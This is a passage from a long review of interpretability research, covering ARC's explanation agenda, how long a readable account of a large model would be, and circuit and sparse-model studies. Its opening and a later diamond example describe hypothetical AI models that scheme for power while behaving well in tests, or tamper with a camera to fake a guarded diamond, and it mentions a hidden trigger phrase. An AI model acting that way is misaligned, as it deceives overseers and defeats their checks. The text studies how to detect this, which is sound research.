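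An explanation has to accept some facts without explaining them, and it is unclear where it should stop. Suppose a model behaves nicely in every test in which the prompt asks it to. An explanation that accepts this as another regularity from the training data could miss that the model is pursuing power and behaves nicely because it predicts that doing so in tests will help it get some. ARC's explanations are supposed to reveal this kind of reason. ARC therefore needs a measure of quality that treats "Obama follows Barack" as an axiom but rewards an explanation for breaking good behaviour down into its causes. Matolcsi doesn't think ARC has a good plan for constructing one.

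Explaining too much would also be a problem. A model might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without learning that gravity is responsible for both. By most standards, an explanation that connected the two facts would be better, so the search for explanations would end up rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never used. It could do this kind of work indefinitely, and might run out of compute before it reached anything related to deception.

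Surprise accounting offers a partial answer, because it accepts a lookup table as the explanation of memorised facts when no other explanation has lower total surprise. One participant in the discussion of Matolcsi's posts suggested a more general answer, which is to use a measure of explanations that closely mirrors training. Training already determines which facts a model memorises and which it derives from others, and such a measure might make the same distinction. It would then not treat deception as an axiom if the model arrives at it by reasoning.

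Matolcsi was not convinced. Training only has to find a model that predicts the data well, and that model can be a schemer. The search for explanations would have to reliably explain the scheming, even when this is irrelevant to the model's performance and doesn't make the explanation simpler, without wasting effort on other irrelevant details.

One researcher at ARC replied that a framework for explaining neural networks would be valuable even if these questions stayed open. After more discussion, the researcher agreed that any realistic use in alignment must deal with empirical regularities, because any model that might be dangerous will have learned from real-world data. The researcher still thought it would be easier to start with purely mathematical tasks and work out what counts as an explanation there, which should make the problem of empirical regularities more concrete.

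That is a reasonable order in which to do research, but it leaves the objection unanswered for now. Winer says that ARC's agenda has developed a lot since Matolcsi wrote, and that much of what is now central to it is missing from his account. But Winer still lists a way to deal with real-world inputs among the things ARC needs, and in 2026 Christiano described the extension from computational phenomena to observations of the world as a second phase of the project.

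Matolcsi raises a related objection about models that rely on things outside themselves, such as a Python interpreter, a search engine or other people. A full explanation of why such a model succeeds would have to cover how all of these work. ARC answered that the explanation only needs as much information about them as the model itself contains. Matolcsi never understood how this fits with ARC's aim of explaining what really happens and not just what the model represents as happening.

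People usually deal with this by referring to goals. For example, they can explain the food in a shop by saying that the staff are competent and that their job is to fill the shelves. But suppose an AI guards a diamond, and a camera shows the diamond in place. "The AI is competent and wants the camera to show a diamond" explains the image equally well whether the AI has protected the diamond or has stolen it and tampered with the camera. Explanations will probably have to mention goals somewhere, and Matolcsi doesn't know how ARC could decide when that is acceptable.

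He gives ARC's ambitious plan about a 0% chance of working, while he remembers others at ARC usually saying 10–20%. He would be impressed by a single method that explains several small networks trained on different algorithmic tasks, but ARC hasn't produced one yet. He also thinks the research may produce something useful even if the main plan fails, much as mechanistic interpretability produced sparse autoencoders.

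### Is finding explanations too hard?

Even if good explanations exist, there may be no efficient way to find them. Federico Adolfi and colleagues studied the problem of finding circuits in MLPs and proved that many versions of it are computationally intractable in the worst case. For example, under standard assumptions, any algorithm that finds the smallest set of neurons that carries out a given behaviour will take impractically long on some networks. Finding an approximate answer is often intractable too. They also found that some less demanding questions about circuits can be answered efficiently.

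These results are about circuits, so they don't apply directly to ARC's explanations, but similar worries do. One commenter on *Returning to ARC* thought the plan sounded like a bet on P = NP, the claim that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but that it isn't really related to P = NP.

The natural reply to worst-case results is that trained networks aren't worst cases. Someone could design a network to hide its structure very well, but real networks come from a training process with limited computation. ARC has built this into what it calls the "train and explain" version of its principle, in which the algorithm that searches for the explanation follows the whole of training instead of starting from the finished weights. It builds the explanation alongside the network, in time proportional to the training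 time. If it took exactly as long as training, it would double the total computation, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding a catastrophe.

Access to the training process can make a network much easier to explain. Suppose training tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output happens to be unusually high. Someone who sees only the final network may find no reason for the high average, because there is none in the network's structure. An algorithm with access to the training process can record that the selection took place.

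ARC doesn't require the estimator to be able to verify the explanation it is given, and argues that this is fine if the procedure that produces the explanations is accurate on average. But such an explanation differs from a proof, which anyone can check without knowing where it came from. If a company handed over a finished model with its explanation, an outsider might be unable to tell whether the company had produced the explanation honestly.

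The plan also requires access to training from the beginning. Matolcsi points out that a company may want to keep building on a model it trained years earlier, in which case ARC might have to ask it to start over. Nobody has shown that ordinary training avoids the hard cases. Christiano's second bet is that explanations are about as easy to find as the networks themselves, and he thinks this one is more likely to fail than to succeed.

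## How long a readable account would be

The four positions disagree first about length. An account in which people look things up could be far longer than the paragraph that Hendrycks and Hiscott had in mind. A commenter in an online discussion of interpretability estimated its length. The commenter defined success as being able to divide a model into parts, understand almost any randomly chosen part very well on its own, and put the parts together to answer interesting questions. The commenter expected the explanation of all the parts to be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion parameters, that would be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages.

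### The sum behind 200,000 pages

The commenter counted ten bits for each word, which is enough to pick one word out of 1,024 equally likely ones. The length of the account is then

words = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10.

This gives 100 million words only if each parameter counts as one bit, an assumption the commenter did not state. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits. If all 16 bits counted, the account would have 1.6 billion words and fill 3.2 million pages.

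At 240 words a minute, reading 100 million words takes about 7,000 hours, or three and a half years of full-time work. The longer version takes 56 years. People read technical accounts more slowly than novels, however. Someone who studied ten pages every working day would need 80 years to finish the 200,000 pages of the shorter version.

A trillion parameters is also no longer especially large. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimated the sizes of closed models from how many obscure facts they could recall. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15 trillion. At one bit per parameter, an account of a model that size would have at least 470 million words.

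The 1,000 is the least certain number in the estimate. The commenter chose it because people can use concepts they already have, so a phrase like "names of rivers" can replace a long list, but there is a limit to how much this helps. The figure is a reasonable guess that no calculation supports, whereas researchers have measured the bits per parameter.

### How many bits a parameter holds

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained language models on biographies of invented people. They chose each person's birth date, university, employer and other details at random, so they knew how many bits the facts contained. A birth date picked from 67,200 possibilities, for example, contains about 16 bits. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times could store about two bits per parameter, so a birth date takes up roughly eight parameters. When each fact appeared only 100 times,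 capacity fell to one bit per parameter. Rounding each weight to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount a model memorised rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra digits stored nothing. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels and found about 0.78 bits per parameter.

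At these rates, an account of a trillion parameters would run to between 78 million and 360 million words. One bit per parameter is therefore a fair assumption, if a little low, and 16 is clearly too many. However, the measurements show how much a model can hold after repeated training on random data, and a model trained on ordinary text may use its weights differently. Morris and colleagues also measured capacity on models with at most 20 million parameters, far fewer than a trillion.

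### Facts that can only be listed

A thousandfold reduction is plausible for a method but not for arbitrary facts. The rule for addition fits in a few lines, however many sums a model gets right. Bojie Li of the company Pine AI (not the Li who is Allen-Zhu's co-author) gives a founding year as an example of an arbitrary fact. Background knowledge may narrow the year to about 500 possibilities, but picking the right one still takes nine bits of information that can't be obtained by reasoning.

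Li divides a model's parameters into those that store facts, those that carry out procedures such as reasoning, and those that handle language. To isolate the facts, Li asked models about 1,300 increasingly obscure questions. Among 93 models of known size, every tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. For models of the same size, being released a month later added about 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the number of parameters needed to store facts had fallen as fast as the number needed for general abilities, each month would have added about 1.3 points. This is good evidence that developers have not found a way to compress facts, but it doesn't show what share of the parameters holds them.

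The estimate of 100 million words would be too low if even a small share of what the model holds were facts that nobody could derive. If such facts made up 1% of a trillion bits, listing them at ten bits a word would take a billion words, ten times the estimated length of the entire account. At 10%, the list would be twice as long as English Wikipedia, which has just over 5 billion words according to Pew Research Center (2026). The estimate is possible only if these facts make up less than a thousandth of what the model holds, or if the account can refer readers to other works.

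Instead of repeating facts such as that Paris is the capital of France, an account of a model could often name a public database and list which of its entries the model has learned. Suppose the database contains a million founding years and the model has learned half of them, in no predictable pattern. Marking which ones it has learned takes one bit for each entry, or a million bits in all. Spelling out those years as well would take another 4.5 million bits, so using the database makes the list only five or six times shorter. The account would still have to write out in full any falsehoods the model has learned, because they are in no database.

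A realistic account would therefore be a long book about methods with a much longer appendix of facts. People would search the appendix like a telephone directory, without reading it through. That is fine for most purposes, but they could miss a dangerous entry, such as a secret phrase that changes the model's behaviour, because it could be a single line.

It is unclear whether researchers could separate what an existing model has memorised from its general methods. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) reports that certain directions in a model's weights serve mainly to recite memorised text. Removing them reduced the recitation but also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that models that had memorised wrong answers still carried out the general computation and built the memorised answers on top of it. A description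 of what such a model has memorised would have to refer to its methods throughout.

Designers could instead keep facts and methods apart from the start. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) proposes a base model for common knowledge and reasoning, and a bank of extra parameters for rare facts. Only a small fraction of the bank is active for any one document. Anyone writing an account of such a model would at least know which parameters to cover in an appendix of rare facts.

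### Shorter accounts leave more out

A length means little unless it comes with a permitted error. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, make this exact for sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The description length of an explanation is the number of bits the message needs, and the best explanation for a given tolerance ε is the shortest one whose error stays below ε. For each token the message takes at most about

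L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits,

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for the strength of each, and log₂ D is the number of bits needed to say which of the D features in the dictionary it is.

In the paper's GPT-2 example, an ordinary autoencoder has 65 of its 25,000 features active. The message must identify each active feature and give its strength in 7 bits, which takes about 1,405 bits in total. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376. A dictionary with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would have only one entry active at a time, but identifying it would take about 2,000 bits. (The paper gives 13,993 for this case, apparently because it multiplies the bits for the entry by the bits for its strength instead of adding them.) The autoencoder's message is the shortest, but it captures only 93% of the variation in the activations, while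 the other two methods lose nothing.

Description length also seems to be a decent guide to readability. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of handwritten digits and compared those with the same error. The one with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes. Autoencoders with fewer active features memorised whole digits, and those with more used small fragments that were harder to interpret. Perfect fidelity is easy to get if length doesn't matter. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that an autoencoder with no limit on how many features it can use could learn to copy its input, which would explain nothing.

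The dictionary also counts toward the length, because the friend needs it to read the message for each token. In the GPT-2 example, the dictionary contains 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, or over 19 million numbers for a single layer of a model with 124 million parameters. A readable account would have to replace most of those numbers with words, and would lose precision each time.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model into simple parts that add up to the original, which makes it possible to check the estimate against a whole model. The model uses about 10,000 of these parts, and about 205 of them for any one token. The parts cover about 28 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back.

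If each part needed an entry of 100 words, the account of this small model would be a million words long, or one word for every 28 parameters. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 36 billion words, seven times the length of English Wikipedia. The estimate of 200,000 pages, or 100 million words, works out to one word for every 10,000 parameters. Replacing each entry with a ten-word label would still take 3.6 billion words. Larger models may well need fewer words per parameter, and researchers may be able to describe many related parts in one entry, but they would have to make the account 36 times shorter than the set of labels to reach 100 million words.

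The number of parts may also be the wrong measure of length. A reader wants a short description of the network's computation, but Bushnaq and colleagues look for a short description of its weights. They say they lack a general measure of how simple a part's computation is. They also suggest that one decomposition could describe the model at several levels of detail, from a short list of the most important parts to a long list that recovers the model's full performance. A reader could then choose the length that suits the question.

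### The 90% test

How much error is acceptable depends on what counts as understanding. The commenter who made the page estimate proposed the demanding standard that an explanation of part of a network should account for 90% of the bits of optimisation that went into it, and that the missing 10% should not be predictably more or less important than the rest. Training narrows down the possible settings of the weights, and each halving of the possibilities is one bit. Roughly, someone could use an explanation that meets this standard to build an AI that works as well as the original would have after 90% of its training compute.

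This is much harder than explaining 90% of a model's performance, because the last stretch of training improves predictions only slightly. Bushnaq and colleagues' original model has a loss (the average penalty for its next-token predictions; lower is better) of 2.71. A version rebuilt from all the parts has a loss of 2.72, which the original reached after 82% of its training compute. When the researchers kept only the parts that seemed to matter for each token, the loss rose to at least 2.94, equivalent to 12% of the compute or less.

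A model that guessed at random among the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8. The version with a loss of 2.72 keeps 99.9% of the original's improvement over random guessing but still fails the test. The version with a loss of 2.94 keeps 97%. The commenter made a similar point about the work on curve detectors in image classifiers, which explained about half of the loss but probably well under 10% of the bits.

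None of these rebuilt models came from a written account, either. Their parts are still lists of numbers, and replacing the numbers with sentences would presumably lose more.

I think the test is a good measure of progress, because it can't be passed by describing only the easy patterns. It is less convincing as a definition of full understanding. The missing tenth of a trillion bits is 100 billion bits, which could encode a lot of behaviour that nobody knows about. The condition on the missing 10% is also hard to check, since researchers would have to know something about what they had missed.

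### Large works that no one person has read

People already use works of this size. The table uses 500 words a page, five words a line of code, a reading speed of 240 words a minute and 2,000 working hours a year. It also uses a round figure of 20,000 pages for the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups in algebra.

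| Work | Approximate length in words | Years to read |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the classification of finite simple groups | 10 million | 0.3 |
| Account of a trillion-parameter model, at 1 bit per parameter | 100 million | 3.5 |
| Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system (about 40 million lines in 2025) | 200 million | 7 |
| The same account, at 3.6 bits | 360 million | 12.5 |
| The same account, at 16 bits | 1.6 billion | 56 |
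| English Wikipedia | 5 billion | 174 |

So the length alone doesn't make an account useless. What matters is whether people can use one piece of it without reading the rest.

This is easiest for Wikipedia. Readers can find its 7 million English articles through titles, links and a search box, and a mistake in the article on Peru doesn't affect the one on photosynthesis. It is harder for the Linux kernel, because one faulty line can crash the machine. But its developers divide it into subsystems with their own maintainers, and they have kept the interface that ordinary programs use stable for decades. A programmer can rely on the documented behaviour of "open this file" without studying the code that does it.

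In mathematics, researchers can use each other's theorems without repeating the proofs, because a theorem states exactly what has been established and under which conditions. About 100 authors relied on this to prove the classification of finite simple groups, in several hundred articles published mostly between 1955 and 2004. Mathematicians treated the classification as finished in the 1980s, but the proof still had a large gap because one case, the quasithin groups, was incomplete. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed it in 2004 with two books totaling about 1,300 pages. Experts overlooked this gap even though every part of the work had a precise statement, so people writing an account of a neural network could easily overlook something too.

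A trained network has some of the features that make these works usable. The small model of Bushnaq and colleagues uses only about 2% of its active parts for any one token, so a reader with a question about one sentence could ignore nearly all of the account. Researchers can also label and index the parts. Different teams could work on different parts, provided that their explanations still held when combined.

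The interfaces between a network's parts are much less clear, because nobody specified what each part would do. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to find parts that are safe to ignore by training their method against an adversarial search for combinations of supposedly irrelevant parts whose partial removal changes the output. The rebuilt model held up fairly well against a 20-step search, but after 160 steps the difference from the original model's predictions was about 30 times as large. They don't expect complete resistance, since some of these combinations would hardly ever matter in practice. But they say it is unclear whether explanations of single inputs can yet be combined into an explanation of the whole model.

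Such an account needs a property that Ayonrinde and colleagues call independent additivity, which means that understanding several features together requires only understanding each one separately. The length of the account is then the sum of the lengths of its entries. Without this property, the account also needs entries for the interactions between features, so the page count could be far too low.

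### A measurement that would settle it

To test the estimate, researchers could pick parts of a model at random, so that nobody could choose the easy ones, and explain each within a fixed number of words. Other people, or programs, would then rebuild the parts from the text alone. Putting all the rebuilt parts into the model at once would show how much training compute the account recovers. Repeating this with longer and shorter explanations would show how fidelity changes with length.

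The most informative step would be to repeat this for models of several sizes and measure how quickly the number of words needed for 90% grows. Suppose the small model, with 28 million parameters, really does need a million words. If the length grows in proportion to the number of parameters, an account of a trillion-parameter model would need 36 billion words. If it grows with the square root of that number, 190 million words would be enough, which is slightly shorter than the Linux kernel.

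## Small models that have been taken apart completely

Researchers have complete or nearly complete accounts of networks that do one small task, such as the Max-of-K models. In language models, they have explained selected behaviours in detail, but have only recently begun to test parts they did not select.

### Networks with a single task

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds whole numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 112 + 3 gives 2. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which amounts to placing it on a circle. Here w is 2πk/113 for some whole number k. The network then combines two numbers using a rule from school trigonometry,

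cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

and gives each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. For any single k, some wrong answer scores 0.998, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of k. The near misses are different for each, so the right answer wins clearly.

That explanation took expert work on a single network. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that extracts such algorithms automatically. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer. One operation selects which positions to read from, another averages the values at those positions, and a third transforms each position separately.

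The method first rewrites the whole network as a RASP program. The translation is exact if a fixed linear operation can replace the network's rescaling step. But the program is useless to a reader because it has a separate variable for every route information can take through the layers. For networks that find the most frequent symbol in a string, the program has 56 lines if the network has one layer and 16,201,616 lines if it has four. The method then removes everything that barely affects the output and replaces tables of numbers with simple named operations where it can.

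Both programs simplify to the same three lines. The program attends equally to all positions, which gives each symbol's share of the string, then uses the shares as scores and outputs the symbol with the highest score. For the string "b a c a", the shares are a half for "a" and a quarter each for "b" and "c". The program for copying a string without repeated symbols is the induction circuit. The program for sorting numbers finds the numbers larger than the current one, favors the smallest of them, and stops when there are none.

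The team trained its networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and extracted programs using inputs of up to 150. It counted an extraction as successful if the program matched the network's answer on at least 90% of inputs, so a successful program may still differ from the network on up to one input in ten.

The team found networks that still worked on the longer inputs for eight of eleven algorithmic tasks, and extracted programs for all eight. On the other three (binary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, and checking whether the number of 1s is even), the networks failed on longer inputs and the extraction failed too. The team also tried 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. Networks worked on longer strings in 14 of them, and the method produced programs for nine.

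The rescaling step was the obstacle in the five remaining languages. The method worked for brackets nested up to two, four or twelve deep but not three, although the network for three made no mistakes at any tested length. There may well be a short program for that network that the method can't find.

The eight-out-of-eight result slightly overstates how well the method works, because the team kept the network that did best on long inputs for each task. When the team trained ten networks per task from different random seeds, all ten networks trained to find the most frequent symbol gave the same program. Only one of the ten trained to count from one number to another gave a program.

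The most worrying cases are six networks that got at least 99.4% of answers right on inputs of up to 50 symbols but did badly on much longer ones. When the team looked only for programs that matched these networks on the short inputs, it found them for three. The other three were also nearly always right on those inputs, but the team's method produced no simple account of how they worked. If large models often work like this, good performance is weak evidence that a model contains a readable algorithm.

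In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues had earlier extracted Python programs from small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory from each step to the next. Their method solved 32 of 62 tasks. It relied on the memory settling into a limited number of distinct states, which happens less neatly in transformers.

Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to be a simple RASP program, because its training data are so varied. It might still contain short programs for particular tasks.

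### One behaviour of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small learned from ordinary web text. In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues explained how it completes the sentence about Mary, John and the store, a task known as indirect-object identification. Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice. Heads in later layers use this to steer attention away from John, and a final group copies the remaining name. The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, including negative heads and the backup heads behind self-repair. On its own, the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

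The account left out the MLP blocks and what the 26 heads do in other kinds of text. Wang's team also fixed the outputs of the heads outside the circuit at their average over similar sentences with other names, so the team didn't have to explain how the model predicts that a name comes next.

### Training a model to have few connections

Gao's team at OpenAI gave each neuron a few dozen connections instead of the usual thousands, hoping to make it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons. After every training step, the team kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights in use and gradually tightened the limit, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The team also limited activations, so that about one in four is active in most parts of the network.

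The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model must choose between two continuations. To find the circuit for a task, the team gave every node an on/off switch. A node here is one neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An optimiser then searched for the smallest set of nodes that could achieve a loss of 0.15 on the task, with every other node frozen at its average over the training text. That loss corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

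The simplest circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In Python, a string that opens with a double quote must also end with one. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. The first MLP block has two relevant neurons. One is active at any opening quote. The other is positive at a double quote and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the "any quote" signal to decide where to look, so it attends from the end of the string back to the opening quote.
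3. The head copies the "double or single" signal from there to the current position.
4. A positive value makes the double closing quote more likely, and a negative value the single one.

Removing everything else leaves the model's performance on the task almost intact, while removing just these parts ruins it.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this is right, the model should fail on long lists, because the same brackets make up a smaller share of a longer text. The team tested this, and the complete model did fail, as did ordinary models of similar ability. The explanation predicted a mistake that nobody had been looking for, which is better evidence for it than the size of the circuit.

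The third circuit the team studied tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines the variable, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. The team is less sure of this account.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of the same ability. This is partly because graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better methods to reduce the extra computation but not eliminate it, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way.

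They also could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a limit that Barez and colleagues still reported in November 2026. GPT-1, Gao's next goal, is larger than that. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) acknowledges that large parts of even the small sparse models remain uninterpreted.

### What to put in place of the missing parts

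To check that a circuit performs a task by itself, researchers have to remove the rest of the network. Later layers take a number from every node as input, so researchers must supply a number for each node they remove, and the result depends on which numbers they choose.

A channel might have the value 5 inside a Python list and 1 everywhere else, in a task whose prompts all take place inside lists. If researchers freeze the channel at its average over the task, it stays at 5, and the rest of the model still receives the signal that it is inside a list. If they use the average over all training text, which might be 1.4, that signal is lost. A circuit that depends on it must then include the channel and whatever computes it, which makes the circuit larger but the explanation more complete.

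Gao's team also tried swapping in activations from a second prompt that differed in only one way. This made good scores much easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair used the same variable name, so the test could not detect the part of the model that copies the name.

The choice of comparison can change which parts look important, and the model's behaviour can't show which comparison is right. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, point out that in the indirect-object task, different heads can appear necessary depending on whether researchers swap the two names or change the sentence template.

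Causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with ones from other texts, is a stricter test than replacing them with any average. Suppose a channel thought to be irrelevant fluctuates between −1 and 1, with an average of 0. Averaging holds the channel at 0, whereas scrubbing makes it fluctuate at random. A circuit that works only when the channel is near 0 will pass the averaging test but fail scrubbing. Scrubbing also requires that activations with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. For example, if an explanation depends only on whether a neuron is on, how strongly it is on shouldn't matter.

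The sparse circuits meet the condition about interchangeable values for some tasks but not others. The condition about irrelevant parts proved much harder to meet than the test that freezes those parts at their averages. Gao and colleagues argue that little is lost by using averages instead, because unnatural activations should damage performance much more often than they improve it. An average is therefore unlikely to make a bad circuit look good.

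### Readable but unfaithful circuits

A replication published in February 2026 gives reasons to doubt that argument. A researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained sparse and ordinary models on simple stories and applied Gao's pruning method to three language tasks. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, and these again looked readable, but four results suggested that the circuits misdescribed the models.

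The most striking result came from a nonsense version of a pronoun task. In the original task, the model continues a sentence about Leo with "he" and one about Rita with "she". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The original task needed only about ten nodes, but pruning had still assembled a mechanism for a task there was no reason for the model to perform.

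Pruning could also discard an important step, leaving a circuit that worked differently from the full model. One head in the full model attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the name, but in the circuit it attended equally to every word. The head still worked because its only remaining channels responded strongly to names and hardly at all to other words.

Individual nodes also had different meanings in the two models. In the pruned model, one node separated questions from statements and helped to choose between a question mark and a full stop. In the full model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence did not indicate whether the sentence was a question.

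The last result concerned sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". During pruning, one name was always a man's and the other a woman's, so a circuit could succeed by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. Only the first rule works when both people are women. The full model was right on 81% of such same-gender sentences. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached the target. Many of the 77 resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right answer when the genders matched. Someone who studied one of these circuits would have wrongly predicted that the full model fails on those sentences.

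A likely cause is that the search selects which nodes to remove, and in a large network it can find removals whose errors happen to cancel. The rescaling step can add to the problem, because removing most nodes shrinks the activations, and rescaling then amplifies the few small contributions that remain. When the researcher fixed the amount of rescaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger. They handled the same-gender sentences better in one model but worse in a smaller one. One commenter proposed removing random or adversarially chosen subsets of the supposedly irrelevant nodes, which would make it much harder for the search to rely on errors that happen to cancel.

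The replication doesn't directly refute OpenAI's circuits. It used different models and set the removed nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their average values. The researcher later wrote that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. The criticism is also of the pruning method, and doesn't settle whether sparse training is a good idea. But it does show that a small, readable circuit is weak evidence by itself. The bracket circuit's correct prediction about long lists is stronger evidence.

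Sheng and Fu found a related problem when comparing circuits. They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters, some of them sparse, to predict the next step of simple proofs. A dense and a sparse model seemed to share many important attention heads, but most of the agreement disappeared when they broke ties between equally ranked heads at random instead of by a fixed rule. Another result was less fragile. In the sparse model, they removed components that appeared in the circuits for combined proofs but not in those for the single steps. Accuracy fell on the combined proofs and mostly held up on the single steps, as it should if the circuits were right.

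### Parts that nobody picked

Gao's team chose its three circuits because they looked simple, but it still explained only some of what their parts do. The quotation circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the network. The six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and parts that the team left out of the description have another 1,217.

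Explaining a chosen behaviour shows that some of a model is understandable. To find out how much, researchers have to sample parts at random and count how many they fail to explain. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) did this with the smallest parts, single nonzero weights, sampled from the MLP blocks of four models. They asked whether a short description could identify when a weight matters across the kind of text the model was trained on.

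They removed one weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and gave those passages to an AI model. It wrote up to 100 short Python functions that tried to pick out the affected places, for example "the current word is 'import' or 'from'". The researchers then removed the weight everywhere except where the function applied, and measured

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀) / (L_∅ − L₀),

where L₀ is the normal loss, L_∅ is the loss without the weight, and L_f is the loss with the weight restored only in the described places. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0008, and restoring it in those places brings the increase down to 0.0002, recovery is 75%. That is just enough to pass. Restoring the weight only in all the other places had to recover no more than 25%. To rule out empty descriptions such as "everywhere", the function could apply to at most half of the text.

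If an AI writes 100 descriptions, one may fit by luck, so the researchers tested the best one again on new text. For the strictest measure, they used ten separate samples and counted a weight only if its average score was high and reliably above that of an uninterpretable weight.

| Model | Same text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
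| Sparse model from the replication (simple stories) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model from the replication | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The conference abstract of *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives 17–35% for the sparse models and 5–9% for the ordinary ones, which match the "new text" column. The strictest column is the better guide, and it shows a wider gap between the two kinds of model because much of the apparent success on ordinary models depended on which text the researchers sampled. The ranking stayed the same whichever of four AI models wrote the descriptions, although the percentages differed by up to about 30 points.

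This is good evidence that sparsity makes individual weights easier to describe, but it also shows that even a sparse model is far from fully explained. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim note that the zero weights need no explanation, and conclude that the great majority of the sparse models' parameters are explained. But zero weights contribute nothing to a model's output. In a model with ten million nonzero weights, a success rate of 15% would leave 8.5 million undescribed.

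The true share of describable weights could be higher, because the functions could refer only to nearby words. For one weight in OpenAI's quotation circuit, a function that used only the current word scored −0.98, far below the pass mark of 0.75. A function that could refer back up to eight words scored 0.83. The functions also could not easily express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person". However, the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so passing this test is much easier than explaining the weight.

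Larger parts are easier to describe. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited how many neurons can be active instead of how many weights can be nonzero. In each layer of their five-layer model, only eight of 8,192 neurons fire at a time. They had an AI model describe 100 random neurons, then tested whether each description could separate passages that activate the neuron from those that don't. The descriptions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

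Circuits in this model were also small. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of the probability the model gives to "eat". Korznikov and colleagues reached the same 95% threshold with at most 50 neurons in 14 of 15 further examples. But each circuit explains only one prediction, and the team tested it by setting every other neuron to zero. This is the procedure that the February replication gives reason to distrust.

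### What would show that the method scales

Gao and colleagues found that making a model larger without increasing the number of nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret. But models become harder to interpret as the number of nonzero weights grows, and a much more capable model will need many more of them.

A convincing result would be a series of sparse models with, say, ten million, a hundred million and a billion nonzero weights, in which the share of randomly chosen parts that people can explain does not fall as the models grow. The explanations would need to remain accurate when researchers randomly replace everything considered irrelevant, and to predict the full model's behavior on inputs that weren't used to find them. The two sparse models in the table can't establish a trend because they differ in training text as well as size.

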